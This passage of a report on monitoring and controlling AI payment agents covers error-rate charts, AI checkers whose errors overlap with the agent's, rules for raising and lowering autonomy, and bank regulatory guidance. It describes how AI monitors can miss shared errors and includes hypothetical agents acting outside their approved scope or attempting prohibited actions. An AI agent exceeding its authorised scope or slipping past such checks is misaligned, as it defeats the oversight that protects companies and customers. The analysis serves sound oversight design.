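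A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from several days. Each day, the company adds the number of errors found to a running total and subtracts a fixed reference value between the acceptable average and the unacceptable one. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later problem.

The reference value is the number of errors that would be equally likely at either rate. When errors are rare and independent, the probability of finding x of them is close to

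e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

where λ is the average. Dividing the probability for λ = 2 by the probability for λ = 0.5 gives

4^x × e^(−1.5)

This ratio equals 1, meaning that the day's result favours neither rate, when

x = 1.5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.08

A day with two errors therefore adds 0.92 to the chart, and a day without errors subtracts 1.08. In this example, the error rate rises to 2 percent on day 6, and the company has set the alarm at 3.

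| Day | Errors in 100 payments | Calculation | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1.08, set to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1.08, set to zero | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1.08, set to zero | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.92 + 0 − 1.08, set to zero | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1.08, set to zero | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 1.08 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.92 + 2 − 1.08 | 2.84 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.84 + 1 − 1.08 | 2.76 |
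| 10 | 2 | 2.76 + 2 − 1.08 | **3.68, alarm** |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of the higher error rate, although no single day looks dramatic.

### What a faster alarm costs

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but also more false alarms. The averages below are calculated from the probability of each possible number of errors in 100 payments. They assume that errors are independent, that the accountant finds all of them, and that the chart is at zero when the error rate rises. The company makes 2,000 payments a day, so the rise from 0.5 to 2 percent adds 30 wrong payments a day.

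| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 2% | Additional wrong payments | Full value at $800 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 180 days | 3.5 days | 105 | $84,000 |
| 3 | about 650 days | 4.5 days | 135 | $108,000 |
| 4 | about 2,400 days | 5.5 days | 165 | $132,000 |

These are payment days, so a threshold of 3 produces a false alarm about once every two and a half years. That threshold seems a good choice for one process. But if the company keeps a separate chart for each of its 40 agents, it will get a false alarm about every 16 days, and staff may start to ignore them.

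The chart is better than a rule applied to each day separately. Raising an alarm on any day with at least four errors would cause a false alarm about once every 600 days, much like the chart with a threshold of 3, but detecting the rise would take an average of seven days instead of four and a half.

Smaller increases take longer to detect, so they can lead to more wrong payments. If the error rate rises only to 1 percent, the accountant finds an average of one error a day, which is slightly below the reference value. The chart then takes more than 23 days on average to reach 3. By then, the company has made over 230 additional wrong payments, compared with 135 after the larger increase. A company that worries about small increases can run a second chart with a lower reference value.

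Checking also takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes per payment, 100 checks take almost 17 hours, or a day's work for two accountants. The company could check 50 payments a day and update the chart every second day, but this would double both the average delay, to nine days, and the number of additional wrong payments, to 270.

None of these charts can keep the company within its $50,000 gross exposure limit. At an error rate of 2 percent, it sends 40 wrong payments a day, worth $32,000 in total, so it passes the limit on the second day. Sampling can catch problems that would otherwise continue for months, but large, sudden faults require checks that run before the bank receives the payment file.

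### Payments the AI is certain about

A company can save money by checking only the payments on which the AI reports low confidence, but this can miss most of the errors. Suppose the agent processes 2,000 payments in a day. It is confident about 1,800 of them and gets 0.4 percent of those wrong, while it gets 1.4 percent of the other 200 wrong. The uncertain payments are more than three times as likely to contain an error, but checking only those would miss about seven of the day's ten errors.

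Monitoring only uncertain cases also fails when something changes. If a supplier moves the invoice total and the model reads the subtotal with high confidence instead, every new error is among the cases rated as certain. The random sample therefore has to include those cases, as well as payments that clerks have already approved. The company can check extra uncertain payments but should leave them off the chart, because they would raise the average number of errors even if the process had not changed.

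Confident errors are also the ones a second AI system may repeat. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev and three language models judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the study compared their verdicts with people's. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer. If the systems had made their errors independently, the figure would have been 50.3 percent. More expensive language models repeated the same errors.

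Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single system, even with the best confidence cut-off chosen after the fact. Some of the apparent errors may be differences of opinion, since people also rate essays differently. Payment amounts are usually less open to opinion, so the figures may not carry over to finance, but they are a good reason not to exempt confident answers from human checks.

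### Can another AI do the checking?

An AI checker can examine all 2,000 payments within minutes. Its usefulness depends on whether its mistakes differ from the agent's. If it catches 90 percent of the agent's ten daily errors, one gets through. If it misreads the same documents the same way and repeats 60 percent of the errors, six get through.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found such shared errors in a study of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model judged another, it overrated models less accurate than itself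 because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. In September 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two answers was better. Each was right in 91 to 93 percent of 400 cases. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

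The formula for invoices from the same supplier also shows how little a second or third opinion adds here. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56,

effective number of judges = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The researchers also formed a panel of ten judges by giving each of five smaller, publicly downloadable models two different sets of instructions. These judges' errors were less correlated, at 0.21, and the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Adding weaker models to strong ones made the errors more independent, but the three strong models alone still had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3 percent compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed group. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find the errors that judges share.

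These experiments involve questions and written answers, so they don't give a catch rate for payments. The invoice company can measure one by giving the checker the 70 known errors from the parallel run, along with errors from later random samples. If the checker catches only 28 of the 70, its catch rate on this agent's mistakes is 40 percent, whatever its general accuracy. People have to find the known errors, because the checker would miss those it shares with the agent.

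Companies also need to know how often the checker flags correct payments, because these false flags can hide a rise in errors. Suppose the checker flags 60 percent of wrong payments and 3 percent of correct ones. If the error rate rises from 0.5 percent to 2 percent, the number of errors quadruples, but the number of flags among the day's 2,000 payments rises by only about a quarter, from about 66 to 83. Most systems for evaluating AI with AI either treat the judge's verdict as the truth or correct it by rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

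A lasting rise in flags is still a valuable early signal, because the checker looks at every payment while the accountant sees only one in 20. A steady number of flags is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, since the checker may have accepted the new errors too.

### Investigate, cap or stop

An alarm helps only if someone knows how to respond to it. Participants in the NIST workshops called for thresholds that trigger a review or correction, and said it was often unclear what should happen after a system detects an anomaly. How often to monitor and how to divide the work between people and software were also open questions. Companies therefore have to set these rules themselves, and can base each response on how much money is at risk while somebody looks for the cause.

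| Response | Signals at the invoice company |
|---|---|
| Investigate by the next working day | The mix of invoices moves beyond its tolerance; clerks' rejections or the AI checker's flags rise for several days; a fixed test case gives a new wrong answer; several suppliers complain about the same thing |
| Cap payments the same day | The chart reaches 3; many fixed test cases change at once; nobody has completed the random checks for two days |
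| Stop payments immediately | The agent attempts a prohibited action; a payment is missing from the log; the payment file contains an item that nobody approved or the rules did not allow |

An investigation is enough for the first group because these signals often have harmless causes. For example, rejections may rise because a new clerk is more careful. The investigator should check 100 payments of the kind that changed, such as photographed invoices, instead of waiting for the random sample to include enough of them.

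When the chart reaches its threshold, the company has direct evidence of more errors and should limit the damage before it knows the cause. It could return to the limits from the first stage of the launch, 200 payments a day of up to $1,000 each, and require clerks to approve the rest. Even at an error rate of 2 percent, the agent would then make an average of four wrong payments a day, worth at most $4,000. But approving the other 1,800 payments at 90 seconds each takes 45 hours, so the company needs about six available clerks or must let some invoices wait.

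A single event is enough for a stop because the company has set these conditions as minimum requirements. Hsu and colleagues likewise treat the Profile's claim as expired once an agent operates outside any part of its stated scope. If the payment agent sends euros to a supplier, the company should stop the agent even if the amount is correct, because the tests covered only dollar payments and the controls that should have prevented the euro payment did not work.

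Each response also needs a named person and a deputy, or the alarm may go unanswered, as Knight Capital's 97 warning emails did. If nobody confirms a chart alarm within two hours, the payment software should apply the cap automatically. The cap stays in place until the company has found the cause and repeated the tests it affects. If the company finds no cause, it should check a fresh random sample before resetting the chart to zero, because the alarm may have been false or the investigator may have missed the fault.

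## When should autonomy be raised, lowered or ruled out?

Under most proposals for raising an AI system's autonomy, the system starts under close supervision, the company records how often people correct it, and the system gets more freedom once corrections become rare. *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, requires accuracy above a threshold, a statistically significant number of real transactions, a complete audit trail and an explanation for every output. It also requires that people corrected no serious errors during the recorded period, and it limits the new permission to the activity that the record covers.

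In IDC's example, an AI system has processed 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days. Clerks changed 15 of its decisions, all on low-value exceptions, so they agreed with the system in 98.8 percent of cases. The system then sends a request to handle routine exceptions alone. This record has advantages over a vendor's benchmark because it comes from the company's own invoices and the clerks produce it as part of their normal work.

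But the 15 changes include only errors that the clerks noticed. If clerks catch 75 percent of errors, the system made about 20. If they catch 40 percent, it made about 38, an error rate of 3 percent. The agreement rate is 98.8 percent in both cases, and it would be 100 percent if the clerks approved everything without reading it.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a more formal rule. They divide the record into periods with equal numbers of outputs and calculate a correction rate for each:

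correction rate = outputs that people corrected / all outputs

The system can move up a level if this rate is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three periods earlier, and a person authorises the move. If the company has a validated quality score, enough outputs must also pass it.

If the true error rate stays at 1 percent while the clerks' catch rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, the correction rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5 percent, which counts as an improvement under the rule. Yet a system with a steady correction rate of 0.1 percent would never qualify. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can mean that reviewers have stopped checking, and they recommend regular seeded errors. Their small pilot, in which an AI model graded the answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition, did not test whether the rule promotes a system at the right time.

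A record also contains few rare events. If none of 1,240 exceptions led to a serious error, the rate of serious errors is probably below 0.24 percent. At 200 exceptions a day, that could still mean almost one serious error every two days. If fraudsters target the company twice a year on average, a 90-day record has a 61 percent chance of containing no attempt.

The record may also come from an older version of the system. If the supplier replaced the model on day 80, only the last ten days, or about 140 exceptions, come from the version being considered for more autonomy.

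### From approval first to override possible

Suppose the invoice company launched payment release with clerks approving every payment up to $25,000. It now wants the agent to send these payments at five o'clock unless a clerk stops them. The clerks would look at only 400 of the 2,000 daily payments, chosen because they are large or unusual.

No payment has ever gone out without approval, so the approval record can't show whether clerks can stop a payment in time, or how many errors they catch when they see a fifth of the payments. The company has to measure both to know whether this will work. With an error rate of 0.2 percent and invented catch rates, the comparison could look like this.

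| Per day | Approval first | Override possible |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that clerks check | 2,000 | 400 |
| Clerks' time at 90 seconds each | 50 hours | 10 hours |
| Wrong payments the agent proposes | 4 | 4 |
| Share that clerks catch | 75% | 30% |
| Wrong payments sent | 1 | 2.8 |
| Full value at $800 each | $800 | $2,240 |

The change saves 40 hours of work, worth $1,600 at $40 an hour, and sends out another $1,440 in wrong payments. It is narrowly worthwhile even if the company recovers none of that money. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, the additional wrong payments would total $3,600 a day, and the company would have to recover more than half of that for the change to be worthwhile. An error rate that is acceptable when clerks approve every payment can therefore be too high when some payments go out without approval.

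The company would need the following evidence before making the change.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the current version's error rate below 0.2%? | An accountant finds no errors in about 1,500 random proposals, taken as they stood before any clerk changed them, and tests large payments separately |
| Can clerks stop a payment in time? | The bank receives none of 100 stopped test payments, most of them stopped in the last 15 minutes |
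| How many errors will clerks catch? | Testers seed errors among all 2,000 payments, including those that clerks won't open |
| What happens in rare situations? | The agent handles constructed cases such as changed bank details and year-end corrections |
| Will the company notice a fault soon enough? | Monitoring finds errors within 22 payment days, when $2,240 a day would reach the $50,000 exposure limit |
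| Can the company go back? | Clerks have spent a full day approving every payment again |

If the results are good, the agent can start with 200 payments a day under the new arrangement. The treasurer keeps approving payments above $25,000.

### Why lowering should need less evidence

Returning to approval first for a day costs the company $1,600 in clerks' time, even if nothing is wrong. If a fault is making 5 percent of payments wrong, or 100 a day, clerks who approve every payment would stop 75 of them instead of 30, which keeps another $36,000 from going out. Lowering the level is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 4.4 percent. A company should be 95 percent sure that the process is working before raising the level, but if it waits until it is 95 percent sure of a fault before lowering it, it will usually wait too long.

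Weber and Taneja's rule has the same asymmetry. The software lowers the autonomy level automatically when the correction rate passes a limit, but raising it again requires new evidence and a new human authorisation. They use a rate over many outputs so that single chance errors don't move the level up and down. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for programming agents, also makes demotion automatic, for example when a model upgrade raises an error measure past its threshold.

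At the invoice company, any clerk on duty should be able to lower the autonomy level without asking the owner, who is the head of accounts payable. If the clerk has to find the owner first, a fault noticed at 4:30 p.m. may be in the bank's file by 5:00. Only the owner should be able to raise the level again, after someone outside the team has confirmed the evidence.

The lower level must also apply to payments already in the queue. Otherwise, the company could lower the level at three o'clock and still send the whole queue at five under the old permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a design in which each approval carries the version number of the agent's authority at that time. If the authority changes before the action takes effect, the number no longer matches and the software rejects the action. Shajari tested the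 design with a simulated stockbroker, so a company would have to test it again with its own bank connection.

### Can people still do the work?

Lowering autonomy only helps if people can take over the work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe that discovered too late that its staff couldn't. For seven years, specialised software had calculated depreciation on its clients' buildings, machines and other fixed assets. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked this function.

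Accountants with years of experience now struggled to do the calculations themselves. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match, because nobody had recorded differences that the old software had handled automatically. The firm had to bring in the software supplier's consultants to trace the errors. It then made training compulsory, and by mid-2017 its accountants' skills were clearly recovering.

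The software had worked so reliably that neither the accountants nor their managers noticed the loss. The one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules left soon after the decision to replace the software. The study covers one firm and an unusually complicated task, and the software was not a language model. It is still a good warning, because an AI system that rarely fails gives people just as little practice.

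The invoice company can keep its clerks in practice by having them process 100 invoices a month without AI and asking an accountant to score the results. At five minutes per invoice, this takes about eight hours. It also tests whether the manual process still works, including the clerks' own logins and the bank's approval screen.

Capacity is harder to maintain. Processing a day's 2,000 invoices by hand would take 167 hours of work. Six clerks can process about 576 in an eight-hour day, so after a five-day outage more than 7,100 invoices worth $5.7 million would be waiting. That may be tolerable if most are due in 30 days and the clerks can sort them by due date. If the company plans to dismiss the clerks, it needs another source of trained people first.

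### Lower the level or narrow the scope?

Companies can also reduce risk by giving the agent less to do without changing its autonomy level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy (who reviews and approves) and agency (what the agent can reach and do) as separate scales. Adding an approver makes a mistaken payment less likely but no easier to reverse.

Narrowing the agent's scope works well when it is clear which invoices cause the errors. When photographed invoices grew to 15 percent of the total, they raised the overall error rate to 0.855 percent. Sending those 300 invoices a day to clerks takes 7.5 hours and returns the agent's error rate to 0.3 percent, while having clerks approve all 2,000 would take 50 hours.

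Autonomy may need to be lowered for only a single field. In *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), a system that combined a language model with simpler methods read the international bank account number correctly on only 80 percent of invoices. The errors often came from confusing a zero with the letter O. A company can stop using the model for that field and let it keep reading the others.

A lower value limit can substantially reduce the money at risk, but it doesn't make the agent more accurate on the smaller payments it still handles. With the mix of large and small invoices assumed earlier, a $1,000 limit sends about 100 payments a day to a person, and those payments account for $840,000 of the daily $1.6 million.

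If nobody knows the cause of the errors, the company should lower the level for everything. But lowering the level changes little if clerks approve without reading, whereas a smaller limit protects the company even then. Shajari also notes that one change can narrow authority in some respects and widen it in others. If the company halves the value limit but also admits foreign suppliers, it should treat the change as an increase.

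### Should some functions stay human-only for good?

MGI Research argues that some functions should never be autonomous, however good the record. It names functions that require personal legal attestation, functions where professionals can legitimately reach different conclusions, and functions that could damage market integrity because their outputs enter published accounts. In MGI's view, the obstacle is the obligation or the accounting standard, so a better model cannot remove it.

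Attestation is the strongest case for permanently ruling out autonomy. When a chief financial officer certifies a company's figures, a named person becomes answerable for them, and software can't take that person's place, however accurate it is. But this argument covers only the certification. Finance chiefs already sign figures that their staff prepared, and MGI Research itself says that AI can prepare the analysis behind an attestation.

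The finance chief can answer for an analysis only if they know its main assumptions, can question them and have time to change the result before signing it. The company could test this by inserting an error into a draft before the review. If the finance chief misses it, they are liable for figures they have little control over.

The argument from professional disagreement is weaker. A performance record can't show that the AI chose the right treatment for the $120,000 software contract, but the same is true of an accountant's choice. Once a written policy settles the question, an AI system can apply it to 500 similar contracts. MGI's two notes are also inconsistent. The earlier one allows AI to assist where no objective standard exists, while the later one classifies such functions as human-only.

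A person should choose the accounting policy, because a company could run the model repeatedly until it recommended the treatment with the highest profit. The company should therefore log every run and have a named accountant justify the treatment it adopts.

MGI's argument about published accounts addresses a real problem, because investors bear the cost of errors they could not prevent. Taken literally, though, it would rule out AI for almost all bookkeeping, since even an $800 supplier invoice ends up in the published expenses. In an earlier note, MGI narrows the category to positions on when to record revenue and to estimates that affect earnings. Yet MGI also accepts AI that calculates a product's standalone selling price by a documented fixed method, although that price affects reported revenue. Human errors harm investors too, so if AI with careful review produced fewer misstatements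 than people working alone, concern for investors would be a reason to use it.

Han takes the opposite approach and lets a financial firm delegate a decision for as long as the firm keeps enough evidence to reconstruct that decision. A bank that loses its records therefore has to reduce the AI's authority, even if the AI's decisions are still accurate. In Han's credit experiment, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which took it across the approval threshold, so the new model could not reproduce the old refusal. Zheng and colleagues likewise allow a system to run at the highest level of autonomy its capability permits when the organisation understands and manages the risks.

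MGI's premises justify reserving particular acts for people, such as signing a certification or choosing between defensible accounting treatments, but not keeping AI out of the preparation. A complete ban is easy to enforce, though, whereas a required review can become a formality even if the rule stays the same. A company that cannot show that its reviewers catch errors therefore has good reason to keep such work human-only until it can.

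### What too much caution costs

Some decisions are useless if they wait for a person. Hsu and colleagues describe a card-fraud system that approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds. Supplier payments are less urgent, but delay still costs money. If 200 invoices a day offer a 1 percent discount for prompt payment and the company misses it because of an approval backlog, it loses $1,600 a day.

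The best field evidence on speed concerns accountants who work with AI. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, describes a study based on a survey of 277 accountants and data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used generative AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, and their firms' reports were 12 percent more detailed. More detail doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. The firms had also chosen to use AI, so they may have differed from other firms in other ways. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, planned a randomised experiment to address this. In a pilot, participants with AI help categorised accounts faster and more accurately.

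Murray also reports that junior staff were more likely than senior staff to accept AI outputs at face value, even when the software had flagged them as uncertain. A company that has juniors approve everything may therefore get little protection from their review.

Reviewing every output can also waste time. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluates about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications and finds that 76 percent needed no human intervention. That figure includes mistakes that a person would recognise immediately, and someone had to examine the results to know which were harmless, so it doesn't show that reviewers could have skipped those checks.

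These studies don't compare unattended AI with people working alone on the same financial task. A company choosing between the two needs that comparison and can get it from its own parallel run. In the invoice company's trial, the clerks made 340 known errors in 40,000 invoices and the agent made 70. With results like these, allowing only clerks to decide would increase the number of wrong payments.

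### Pressure on the person who decides

IDC expects human review to become unworkable within two to three years, and advises companies to assess which activities will need less oversight within 24 months. It also warns that failing to automate a suitable activity may come to count as a lack of due care. Such a plan can help a company prepare, but it can also lead the company to treat a forecast as a deadline. Suppose the invoice company's January budget already assumes two clerks instead of ten. When the head of accounts payable reviews the agent in December, rejecting it would mean going over budget, so the head is likely to accept a borderline result.

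The company can reduce this pressure by writing down the criteria before it sees the results and leaving the savings out of the budget until the agent has passed. It should also keep a record of rejected requests, so that nobody can keep repeating the assessment until the agent passes. The clerks have the opposite incentive because their jobs may depend on the agent staying restricted, and they can make it look worse by changing correct proposals. Someone whose pay and job don't depend on the result should draw the sample and score it.

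## What do regulators and auditors expect at launch and afterwards?

No regulator has to approve the invoice company's payment process before launch. The company is paying its own bills, so its main legal duties concern its accounts. A bank that ran the same process would also answer to banking supervisors. If the bank's AI scored loan applicants or traded securities in the European Union, detailed laws would also apply. Supervisors also publish guidance, which describes good practice but is not legally binding.

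### Validation before use at US banks

In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the models banks use to estimate things like loan losses. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

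Validation generally comes before a model's first use. For a model that predicts loan defaults, reviewers would examine its design and data, compare its predictions with actual defaults, and keep checking whether it still works as customers and markets change.

A bank can use a model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need. It should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Suppose a bank's old credit model fails after a sharp rise in interest rates, and validating the new one will take 30 working days. If the bank limits the new model to 20 loans a day of up to $10,000 each, it will lend at most $6 million through the model before validation is complete. It should also record which loans the model approved, so it can review them if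 the validation fails.

The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. An outside accountant who scores the invoice company's test sample may have the expertise and independence, but lacks the standing if the head of accounts payable can ignore the result. The agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about which department does it. If internal audit takes part, it generally checks whether the review process works instead of repeating the validation.

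The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. But the agencies can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank used the invented company's invoice process, the guidance would not cover the fixed price check, the language model or the agent. The bank would have to use its own risk management to decide what to test.

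The guidance can also cover only part of a process. If a statistical model calculates an applicant's credit score and an agent uses the score to refuse the loan, the guidance applies to the model but not to the agent. Similarly, in money-laundering detection, the general guidance now covers a statistical model that flags suspicious transfers but not an agent that closes those alerts. The agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on money-laundering models, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that nothing replaced the statement's clarifications about duplicate testing and rapid updates.

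The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published an AI framework for state examiners. The OCC published its own framework for national banks in November.

### The OCC's framework for AI agents

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers systems with modest abilities. The framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

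The OCC's AI examiner framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that departing from it is not in itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem the bank must correct. But existing law still applies. For example, a US lender that refuses a loan must be able to give the applicant specific reasons, whether an employee or an agent made the decision.

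The OCC's framework has 16 components, covering subjects such as permitted use, human oversight, testing and suppliers. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what a system should and should not do, which data it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state these boundaries in terms they can test. For example, a bank can test "sends payments of up to $25,000 to accounts on file" more readily than "handles routine payments". Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The OCC could therefore question a payment in euros by an agent approved only for dollars, even if the supplier received the right amount.

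The strictness of controls should depend mainly on what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for classifying a use: the consequences of the system's decisions, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (including whether the bank built or bought the system).

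These factors lead to four illustrative tiers, with no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each. Tier 4 is the lowest risk, for systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is the highest, for systems with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances. This numbering is the reverse of the Agent Reliability Profile's, in which T4 agents act without anyone's approval. A bank that uses both has to say which scale it means, or someone could read "tier 4 payment agent" as low risk when the agent can make payments without approval.

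The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, approval before an action and active monitoring by someone who can intervene in practice. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop an action. Large numbers of approvals, or too little time to intervene, can make oversight ineffective, as with the clerk at the invoice company who has nine seconds for each payment. A record showing that the clerk approved every payment would not help the bank if an examiner asked how long each approval took.

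Some principles from the April guidance can also inform the validation of agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the possible consequences, the rate of change, how much outputs vary and its reliance on outside models. Steptoe notes that validating an agent once may not be enough if new instructions or a supplier's update can change its behaviour. Monitoring may have to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

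The OCC also includes tests that use one language model to judge another. The two models may make the same errors, so a bank would need to measure what share of errors the judge catches before relying on such tests.

Vendors can change a bank's risks without the bank buying anything new. The National Law Review points out that existing vendors may add AI functions, replace a model or start using agents that interact with the bank's systems. A vendor may also depend on a model from a company with which the bank has no contract. Suppose the invoice software's vendor promises customers 60 days' notice of a new model, but the model's developer gives the vendor only 30. The vendor can't keep its promise, and the bank will find out too late unless it asked about the vendor's contract with the developer. Greenberg Traurig stresses that a bank generally remains accountable for the risks of work it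 outsources.

The framework covers failures in which the system keeps running but does the wrong thing. An outage plan that starts only when the software stops responding would miss an agent that is sending money to the wrong accounts. A bank may therefore need circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically at a set limit, and tested ways to suspend an agent, continue the work without it and compensate affected customers.

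The framework is less clear about whether boards should set a separate "risk appetite" for AI, a statement of how much risk the bank is willing to take. Examiners should not require one, but under the governance component, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, the board and senior management may establish one. A separate statement is therefore optional, but it is unclear which choice an examiner would prefer. A bank could resolve this by adding AI limits to its existing risk appetite, such as a maximum daily value for payments made without prior approval.

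### Singapore, Canada and the United Kingdom

Singapore's central bank, MAS, issued guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions on 7 October 2026. They cover testing, monitoring and change management. Institutions have two dates to prepare for, October 2027 and October 2028. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk.

In its November 2025 consultation draft, MAS graded each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relied on it. Reliance here is close to effective autonomy. MAS plans to consult separately on agentic AI in 2027. A bank that launches a payment agent before then will probably have to review its controls again, including any it based on SAFR.

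Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. This supervisory guidance on model risk explicitly covers AI and machine learning. It calls for a review independent of the developers before deployment and after significant modifications, and it treats a model's autonomy as one factor in its risk rating. The US agencies, by contrast, have excluded generative and agentic AI from their general model guidance.

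In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles (SS1/23) have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles include independent validation and cover AI models. The Financial Conduct Authority relies mainly on general rules about treating customers fairly and on holding named senior managers responsible. A British bank therefore has no official test for its payment agent to pass, and a senior manager may have to explain why the bank considered its own test sufficient.

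### The EU's binding rules for trading algorithms

In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 is binding on investment firms that use algorithms to trade, whether or not those algorithms contain AI. It shows what mandatory checks on autonomous processes can look like, though it doesn't apply to a company paying suppliers.

Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must have a clear method for developing and testing it. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules and works under stressed market conditions. The firm must run them in an environment separate from live trading, and someone designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. Buying the software from a vendor doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility.

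The firm must also control deployment by setting limits in advance on the number of financial instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. These limits are the legal counterpart of the invoice company's capped first release.

Live trading also requires controls on individual orders and a "kill function" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. The firm must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the relevant event. When an algorithm trades thousands of times a minute, alerts are useful only if someone reads them promptly.

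Every year, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, its approval process and its plans for disruptions. The risk function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The yearly stress test includes twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. If the invoice company followed the same rule and its peak day had 3,000 invoices, it would test with 6,000. The test could reveal that the payment file isn't ready by five o'clock or that a clerk's stop arrives too late.

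The regulation requires firms to test and specifies some of the conditions, but it sets no maximum error rate for trading decisions, so each firm has to decide whether the results are good enough.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The category doesn't include invoice processing or credit scores for companies.

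The company that develops a high-risk system or puts it into service under its own name is the *provider*. A bank that builds its own credit model for its lending business is therefore a provider. It needs a risk management process, suitable data, technical documentation, logs and adequate accuracy. Before launch, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider can do this without an outside assessor.

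The system's design must also let people oversee it. They must be able to understand its limitations, ignore its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. The Act sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, so a seeded-error test would be useful evidence but isn't a specific legal requirement.

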